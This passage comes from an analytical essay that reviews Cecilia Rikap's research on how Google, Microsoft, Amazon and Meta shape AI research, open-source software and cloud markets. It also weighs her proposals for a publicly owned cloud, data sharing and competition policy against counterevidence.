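The patent counts cover everything the companies invent, so to study AI in particular, Rikap turned to conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their most important work. For *Varieties of corporate innovation systems* (2024; earlier version circulated as *Same End by Different Means*), she collected the presentations at 14 leading AI conferences from 2012 to 2020 and built a network linking organisations whose researchers had written papers together. Google and Microsoft gave the most presentations and were the most central in the network. She also found about 100 universities and public research organisations with scholars who were also working for Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Facebook (now Meta).

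Rikap gives each company's strategy a name. *M&A in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces her table rating the four companies on each kind of evidence.

Microsoft is the "frenemy" because its network includes competitors and many Chinese organisations. Of its 100 most frequent co-authors between 2014 and 2019, fifteen were in mainland China and three in Hong Kong. Rikap explains in *Who learns and who profits in the era of AI?* that most other Western organisations in the network seldom published with Chinese ones, so Microsoft connected the two groups. Microsoft also ranked highest as an investor in start-ups, but low on patents.

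Microsoft's role in connecting Chinese and American researchers may now matter less. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the share of papers they write jointly has been falling. Chinese researchers also depend less on Microsoft for introductions, since authors based in China led 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double the share in 2020.

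Google, the "university", worked on the widest range of AI topics, including fundamental ones, and scored highest on conference committees, patents and acquisitions. Rikap found that this gave it no clear business advantage. That finding is now dated, because Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through its cloud. The "university" label is dated too, because the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had begun to delay or block papers that might help competitors.

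Amazon's strategy is "secrecy". It presented little and had few scholars with double affiliations, yet it advertised the most AI jobs of the four. New staff brought in what they had learned elsewhere, and Amazon published little of what they then did. An independent ranking by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is consistent with this. *Using PARAT to Rank Companies by Top AI Conference Publications* lists Microsoft, Google, IBM, Facebook and Samsung as the companies with the most AI publications, and Amazon is not among them.

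Facebook's research was "application-centred", meaning it was closely tied to the company's own platforms. One speciality was teaching computers to recognise actions in video. The description fits the years Rikap studied, but in 2023 the company released Llama, a family of general-purpose language models that outsiders could build on.

### Does a central position give control?

Rikap thinks Google and Microsoft can use their position to set priorities for the whole field. In her network, they link many organisations that have not worked with each other directly. Google's interests could therefore spread to laboratories that have never dealt with Google, but ideas can also travel the other way along the same links. The University of California is the top co-author for all three cloud giants, but that would be poor evidence that it controls them.

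In Geoffrey Hinton's case, Google followed an academic's lead. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades, and Google hired him after his group at the University of Toronto showed in 2012 how well the networks could recognise images. Yann LeCun had a double affiliation, as a professor at New York University and Meta's chief AI scientist. He argued publicly for years that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta spent heavily on building them.

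Conference committees are a more direct route to influence. Nine of the 39 people on the organising committee of NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, were from Google in a year when Google also had the most accepted papers. Rikap says that such members decide which papers the conference accepts. But some committee members run workshops, tutorials or publicity instead. Thousands of reviewers, who are not told the authors' names, do most of the judging. Companies also come to conferences to learn about new research. In *A Firm Scientific Community*, Baruffaldi and Poege (2020) found more than 5,000 firms among the sponsors and authors at computer science conferences since 1996, and studied how scientists' knowledge reaches these firms.

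Rikap's case is stronger on the content of research. She cites Klinger and colleagues, who found that private companies, particularly the technology giants, were leading the field towards methods that need large amounts of data and computing power. Academics might have adopted these methods anyway, since they worked. But the shift put universities at a disadvantage, because few could afford the computers. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. Universities still produced the most highly cited papers. Companies thus dominate in building large models but have less control over the ideas behind them.

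Company funding can also broaden research. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT series. *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, argues that critics overlook such spillovers. The example fits poorly with a theory of knowledge capture, since Google paid for the work and a rival had the first great commercial success with it.

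All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, so hiring talented people does not secure them permanently. Google later brought one of them, Noam Shazeer, back through a deal with his start-up that reportedly cost $2.7 billion, far more than a university could offer. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, whom Rikap cites on the number of AI professors leaving for industry, also found that the students left behind founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. This is stronger evidence of harm than the co-authorship network, because it concerns what changed after the professors left.

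Rikap's sample ends two years before ChatGPT launched. OpenAI and Anthropic now influence what academics study mainly through the models they release, often without publishing how they made them. A map of conference papers would miss most of this influence.

### Why companies give code away

Big Tech can also profit from open-source software, even though anyone can read, use and change the code. Some early licences required people who distributed an altered version to share it on the same terms, a rule known as copyleft. Newer licences such as Apache do not, so a company can put free code into a product it sells without sharing its changes. Microsoft, once hostile to open source, bought GitHub, the main website where programmers share code, for $7.5 billion in 2018. It used code stored there to help build Copilot, its AI programming assistant.

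One reason companies give code away is that outsiders improve it. In October 2018, about 19,000 people were contributing to Microsoft's code editor, 10,000 to Facebook's React Native and 9,300 to Google's TensorFlow, a library for building machine-learning programs. Rikap reports that people from outside the company that owned the project made up 59% of contributors to Microsoft's editor, 83% to React Native and 41% to TensorFlow. She seems to have subtracted all of each company's developers on GitHub from the project's total. If so, the true shares were higher, because Microsoft's 7,700 developers cannot all have worked on one editor. A headcount is still a poor measure of who did the work, since it counts someone who fixed one line the same as an engineer who maintains the program full time.

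Free code can also become a standard. Programmers who learned TensorFlow wrote software that worked well with Google's other products, and the company's new hires already knew the tools. Google lost this advantage when most researchers moved to PyTorch, a rival library from Facebook, which handed it to an independent foundation in 2022.

Phone makers adopted Android, Google's operating system for phones, because it was free, and Google negotiated for them to install its search engine and app store. Google earns advertising revenue from the searches and charges developers a fee on sales in the store. Its power here comes from the contracts, since the free code by itself does not tie a manufacturer to Google. Amazon, for example, builds its Fire tablets on Android's open-source code and runs its own app store on them.

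### Meta, Llama and Muse

Meta had no cloud business through which to profit from Llama. In her lecture slides *Planning (AI) innovation*, Rikap quotes the reasons Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave investors for releasing its models openly. He said that outsiders' work would make the models cheaper to run, and that a popular model could become an industry standard, making it easier to fit new inventions into Meta's products. Openness would also help Meta recruit. The company would lose little, because its main advantages were its own data and products.

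Companies that downloaded Llama still needed computers to run it, and many rented them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Rikap concludes that Meta depended on its rivals to make its model useful. But court documents made public in 2025 showed that some companies that hosted Llama shared revenue with Meta.

Rikap also describes a "hidden clause" requiring companies with more than 700 million users to get a separate licence, and says it was meant to stop others from building too large a business on Llama. But the clause was in the published licence, and it counted users at the time Meta released the model. It therefore applied only to companies that were already that large, and a start-up that later passed the threshold by using Llama would not have needed a separate licence.

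Meta was free to stop giving away its best work. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced. Its leading models are now the Muse family, and in October 2026 it introduced the most capable of them, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. People who downloaded Llama can keep using it, but they cannot count on Meta for a free successor.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese open models

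Chinese companies have become the main source of powerful models that anyone can download. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that these models seemed to have caught up with, or even overtaken, models from elsewhere in capability and adoption. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored one point lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on an independent index and cost 60% less per task. In 2023 Rikap wrote that open models posed no serious threat to Microsoft and OpenAI, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

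She now argues that the cloud giants gain from the competition. On its *AI & Tech* page, Common Wealth summarises her June 2025 briefing, *Heads I Win, Tails I Win*, as saying that competition favours "the US companies who dominate the cloud". In her slides, she lists three benefits. Cheap models lead more people to use AI, which sells more computing. They also put pressure on AI start-ups rather than on the owners of data centres. The third benefit is a "regulatory shield", since American companies can point to China when governments propose to restrain them.

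AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), from an American research group critical of Big Tech, makes much the same case. It appeals to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper and so raises total consumption. Morningstar's *DeepSeek's R1 Launch Shows There Are No Moats Among Large Language Models*, by financial analysts who are not critics of Big Tech, also predicted that cloud use would grow as model prices fell. Victor's *Eyeing Higher Margins, AWS and Other Cloud Providers Embrace DeepSeek* reported that Amazon and other providers quickly offered DeepSeek's R1 to their customers. The three giants' combined share of the cloud market was almost unchanged in late 2025, months after R1 appeared.

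But a customer can also run an open model without them. Saudi Aramco installed DeepSeek in its own main data centre, according to Fudzilla's *China uses cut-price AI to break the US tech chokehold* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Small versions run on a good laptop, but the full R1 needs a server with several expensive chips, which many small companies can't afford. They can still choose among providers. S&P Global's *China's DeepSeek Triggers Cycle Of Disruption* (2025) notes that Alibaba and Huawei also offered DeepSeek on their clouds.

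DeepSeek's history weakens the claim that nobody can build an advanced model without Big Tech's computers. It trained R1 on 512 Nvidia chips for $294,000, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). The underlying model cost about $6 million more, but even the total is tiny by the standards of American laboratories.

*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, concludes that AI looks competitive, partly because developers can now start from an open model instead of training their own. This is compatible with Rikap's argument, since many new AI companies may all rent computing from the same three cloud providers. But when Amazon hosts DeepSeek, it sells computing time to run a model that its competitors can also offer and that customers can take elsewhere. Amazon can still make a great deal of money this way,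 especially from customers whose data and other software are already in its cloud. However, little of that money comes from exclusive knowledge of the model, and Rikap's theory was built to explain profits from exclusive knowledge.

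## What Rikap proposes, and the objections

Rikap wants governments to build a publicly owned alternative to the cloud giants. She thinks the usual remedies, competition law and AI regulation, leave the source of the giants' power in place. She called for a public European cloud in her article *Enclosing the internet*, and her later work sets out who would run it and how to pay for it.

### Competition law and AI regulation

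A competition authority usually defines a market, such as online search, and asks whether one company dominates it. Rikap argues that this method overlooks companies that draw power from many connected markets and from firms they do not own. She also expects little from break-ups. In *A Progressive Roadmap for Expanding European Digital Sovereignty*, Rikap (2025) predicts that the pieces of a divided Google would keep sharing data, as she says Alibaba and its legally separate affiliate Ant Group do.

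Rikap wants authorities to examine whole networks and treat a chokepoint or a panopticon as a possible abuse. *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (Rikap, Durand and colleagues, 2024) would also forbid the tech giants from buying, funding or allying with complementary firms when this extends their control.

Competition law is more flexible than this criticism suggests. British merger rules cover influence without ownership, so the UK authority could examine Microsoft's hold on OpenAI. Courts can also make a company share what it knows. In September 2025 a US judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to give competitors some of its search data.

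An older case suggests what such orders can achieve. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly AT&T settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license its existing patents for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that inventions building on those patents then increased by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. They found no increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T kept its monopoly. This fits Rikap's view that opening code or data will not be enough while the cloud giants control the marketplace.

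Rikap objects that AI regulation covers how people use the technology but not who builds it and profits from it. She made this criticism in 2024 about President Biden's executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, and the European Union's AI Act. She said the Act's exemption for open models favoured Meta. But companies that release open models must still publish a summary of their training data, and the exemption excludes models trained with computing power above a set threshold, which Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model exceeded.

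Rikap and colleagues would ban the use of AI to assess people for welfare benefits, process immigration cases and manage workers, and its use in surveillance and weapons. But Rikap argues that rules on how AI is used leave the same companies in charge.

She also thinks debate about what AI may do draws attention away from those companies. In her Green European Journal interview, she complained that people marvel at AI agents, or fear them, instead of asking who develops them and for what purpose. In 2024 she noted that managers at OpenAI and Big Tech were themselves asking for rules on how AI is used.

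Researchers who fear dangerous AI reply that it would be dangerous no matter who owned it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who has stayed in academia, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that its operators could not control, would be just as dangerous in a public data centre. Rikap wants public models to be open source, which could increase the danger because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

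The two concerns are compatible, though. Commercial pressure can lead a company to release a model before testing it properly, so people worried about safety have reason to care who owns the models. Bengio himself proposed a network of publicly funded, non-profit AI laboratories in 2023.

### Data solidarity and the health-care example

In *Enclosing the internet*, Rikap argued that algorithms trained on data from Europe, and developed with European universities, should be publicly available. In her 2024 Common Wealth report, she also calls for developers to publish the data they train large models on, which goes well beyond the summary the AI Act requires. She also wants reciprocity, so that a company could use public data only if it shared its own for public research. Companies would bear the cost of both measures.

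Rikap illustrates the need for reciprocity with GraphCast, a forecasting model that Google trained on records from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body. She objects that Google learns from public data and can sell the resulting services. In this case the public got something back, because Google published GraphCast's code and the centre drew on the same line of research for its own AI model, which has produced daily forecasts since February 2025.

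Rikap takes the idea of "data solidarity" from the health-policy scholars Ilona Kickbusch and Barbara Prainsack. It means sharing data between people and countries for a common purpose, and she develops it mainly through health care. Countries would pool anonymised electronic health records, and researchers could combine them with data on income, housing or pollution. In 2024 she suggested that the World Health Organization hold the data, and in her 2025 brief she suggested a public data agency for Europe.

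The custodian would release extracts only for research in the public interest, and the results would have to remain public. Rikap hopes for more work on prevention and on the social and environmental causes of disease, because she thinks medical research focuses too heavily on drugs. A team studying asthma, for instance, could compare hospital admissions with damp housing and traffic fumes across several countries. For consent, she imagines a short message in the app of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) telling patients which data they would share, who would use them and why. Patients could easily opt out, and those who took part could see the findings.

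Anonymity would be hard to guarantee. A date of birth, a district and a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify someone, and each added dataset makes identification easier. Many people may also refuse consent. When the NHS planned to collect family doctors' records centrally in 2021, more than a million people in England opted out within about a month, and the government shelved the plan. The WHO is a weaker custodian than in 2024 because the United States left in January 2026.

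The European Health Data Space, whose safeguards Rikap cites with approval, will test a similar arrangement. National bodies will let approved applicants analyse records inside secure computer systems, and patients will be able to opt out. Most of the rules on research will apply from 2029. Companies can apply too, so the scheme is more open to business than Rikap's proposal.

### A research institution and a publicly owned cloud

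The 2024 report also calls for governments to fund a public research institution, preferably international, to develop large AI models. Rikap says the institution would need purpose, processing power, public data, adequate pay and peers to attract researchers from Big Tech. By peers she means hundreds of experienced colleagues, in place of the usual professor with a group of students.

*Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* makes this institution part of a much larger plan. Rikap wrote it with Durand, the social scientists Edemilson Paraná and Paolo Gerbaudo, and the technology critic Paris Marx. They gathered contributions for it from more than 40 people and organisations in under two months. Marx explains in Disconnect's *Why we must reclaim digital sovereignty* that the five writers wanted to give countries an alternative to American or Chinese technology.

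Under their plan, non-profit international consortia would run data centres and the networks connecting them. New public institutions, with seats for governments and civil society, would govern shared platforms such as search engines and large AI models. Private companies could sell software in a public marketplace, and governments would buy from it to guarantee demand. Taxes on large digital companies' revenue in each country would help pay for the system.

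The 2025 brief adds that public bodies should buy digital services only through this system. Trade unions, civil society groups, the research agency and contributing governments would have seats on its governing body, and members' terms would be staggered to preserve experience.

According to Critical Takes, Rikap proposes in *The Rulers* that an autonomous international body run the cloud, starting with health services. A tax on intellectual monopolies' profits would fund it. That tax would need a legal test for which companies are intellectual monopolies, and a tax office would struggle to apply her definition. A tax on digital revenue avoids this problem but also falls on companies that earn no rent.

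The book also calls for democratic planning, in which citizens and governments decide together, at local, national and international levels, which technologies to develop. Rikap's 2025 brief gives a small example from Chile, where officials have a digital map of almost 80 social and environmental indicators for every square kilometre of the Antofagasta region. They can use it to decide where companies may build data centres. The map can show that a site is short of water, but people who disagree about whether jobs matter more still need a way to decide.

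### Money and people

Governments spend far too little to match the cloud giants. At the start of 2026 Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Alphabet planned $175 billion to $185 billion. Microsoft had spent $72 billion in the previous six months. These sums include some things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. In 2025 Britain promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030, or roughly £400 million a year, which is about what Amazon planned to spend in a day.

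The EU and its members have put about €10 billion into AI supercomputers for 2021 to 2027. Anthropic spent nearly as much on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. The EU also hopes to raise €20 billion for larger "gigafactories", part of which would be private money.

Digital taxes would help, but not enough to close the gap. Buenos Aires province, which Rikap praises for taxing digital services early, collected $14.5 million from 2021 to 2024. Britain's digital services tax brings in about £800 million a year, twice what the government plans to spend annually on public computing. Such taxes are also vulnerable to American pressure. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

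Finding enough people looks easier than finding the money. Rikap counts 276 authors on OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report and concludes that no university or start-up could build such a model alone. But the Chinese start-up DeepSeek built advanced models with just over 200 authors across its five main papers. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000. CERN, the European physics laboratory and one of the institutions on which Rikap models her proposal, has shown that public science can organise groups of this size. Pay is a bigger obstacle, because Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers more than $100 million each in 2025.

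Rikap accepts much of this. In *Enclosing the internet* she wrote that "the chances are that Europe will never catch up" in cloud computing, but that it has the scientific base to try. She now argues that countries should share the cost. She also sees little chance of replacing Nvidia's chips soon and suggests that Europeans buy them jointly. A publicly owned cloud would therefore still depend on at least one of the companies she calls intellectual monopolies.

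However, a public system does not have to match Amazon to be useful. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model with open training data and code, which they had trained on a public supercomputer. It was well behind the best commercial models, but it meets Rikap's demand for disclosure. A government could also afford a health-care platform. The NHS contract with the American software company Palantir, which Rikap criticises, was worth £330 million over seven years. She gives the figure as £480 million, which was the contract's maximum value.

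Her case for building the most advanced models publicly is weaker. She cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.53% over a decade. That estimate relied on early evidence of what AI could do and is now out of date. If it were right, it would also be a reason for governments to spend less on such models.

### Delivery, surveillance and deadlock

Governments may fail to deliver even a modest cloud. In 2012 France put public money into two national cloud companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy, which never won enough customers. Britain cancelled a supercomputer in Edinburgh in 2024 and revived it the following year. berthub.eu's *But how to get to that European cloud?* argues that businesses won't naturally buy unproven cloud services, and that industrial policy goes wrong when politicians don't understand the industry.

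Rikap answers the first problem with guaranteed public purchasing. She argues that states can run digital services well, citing Uruguay's state-owned telecommunications company, which supplied the infrastructure that put 94% of households online, and Pix, the Brazilian central bank's popular payment system. But if hospitals had to buy everything through the public cloud, they couldn't leave when it served them badly. They would face the same difficulty Rikap describes for Amazon's customers, and the cloud's managers would have less reason to improve the service.

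A public operator could also misuse what it can see across the network, especially if it holds health records. Rikap's safeguards are the mixed governing body, its independence from any one government, and an enforceable treaty against digital surveillance. Independence would make it harder for a single government to demand records, but police and courts in the country where a data centre is located could still try to seize its data. Governments that want to spy would also be the least likely to honour the treaty.

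International agreement may never come. Rikap and colleagues concede that the United Nations is divided and exposed to lobbying, and suggest starting with regional projects. They take the Universal Postal Union and the International Telecommunication Union as precedents, but those bodies coordinate national networks rather than run them. The European weather centre is a better precedent because it operates shared supercomputers for dozens of countries. Its members also agree on its narrow job, which is an argument for starting with a single service.

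### What governments have adopted

Rikap has advised Brazil and UNESCO, among others, but it is hard to trace any government's policy to her. *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* grew out of a September 2024 open letter supporting Brazil's digital sovereignty, signed by economists including Thomas Piketty, Mariana Mazzucato and Acemoglu. Brazil's Supreme Court had suspended the social network X after the company refused to block accounts. Since then, the state technology company Serpro has offered a government cloud in its own data centres, but its suppliers include Amazon and Google. This gives Brazil more control over where its data are stored, but the country still depends on companies that Rikap wants governments to stop using.

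Her audience is still small. WOZ's *Im Orbit der Giganten* (2026) describes her addressing about a hundred people at the UN's AI for Good conference in Geneva while technology companies occupied the main stages. The European Parliament helped fund her 2025 brief, but the brief states that it does not represent the Parliament's view.

European governments have become more worried about depending on American suppliers, mostly for reasons unrelated to Rikap's work. In 2025 the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor lost access to a Microsoft email account after US sanctions. Rikap writes that this completely paralysed the court's work, but Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole.

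Many Europeans would rather switch to a local company than wait for an international public cloud. IViR's *From groceries to gigabytes* reports that the Dutch central bank has replaced Amazon with STACKIT, which belongs to the owner of the Lidl supermarkets. *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026), by the Dutch think tank Clingendael, identifies three workable routes that combine different forms of ownership with open-source software, and notes that some organisations have already begun.

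Rikap replies that a European giant could exploit its customers just as an American one does. Justin Nogarede, a digital policy expert, similarly told AK EUROPA, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, that replacing American companies with European ones would reduce dependence but would not be enough. Still, a bank that fears American sanctions gains something immediately from using a European supplier.

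The EU has also invested in "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers. Rikap objects that they supply computing power but no marketplace for software. She also considers a single cloud more convenient than Gaia-X, a European project to connect separate providers under common rules.

Competition rules have moved further. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban charges for switching cloud providers, although customers will still have to rewrite software that depends on one provider's tools. The Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced inquiries into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds belong in this group and whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing.

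In June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be gatekeepers, although neither met the Act's numerical thresholds. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (European Commission, 2026) lists the cost of switching, the companies' large ecosystems and their AI partnerships among the reasons. This reasoning is close to the network analysis that Rikap says competition policy lacks. In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission had a draft decision and planned to adopt it in November. The companies would have six months to comply once it took effect.

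The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, welcomed the preliminary decision in *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* and accused the two companies of extracting rents from European businesses and governments. Gatekeepers may not use business customers' private data to compete with them, so designation would restrict one of the main uses of what Rikap calls a panopticon. It would not give Europe a cloud of its own, and the case does not cover Google.
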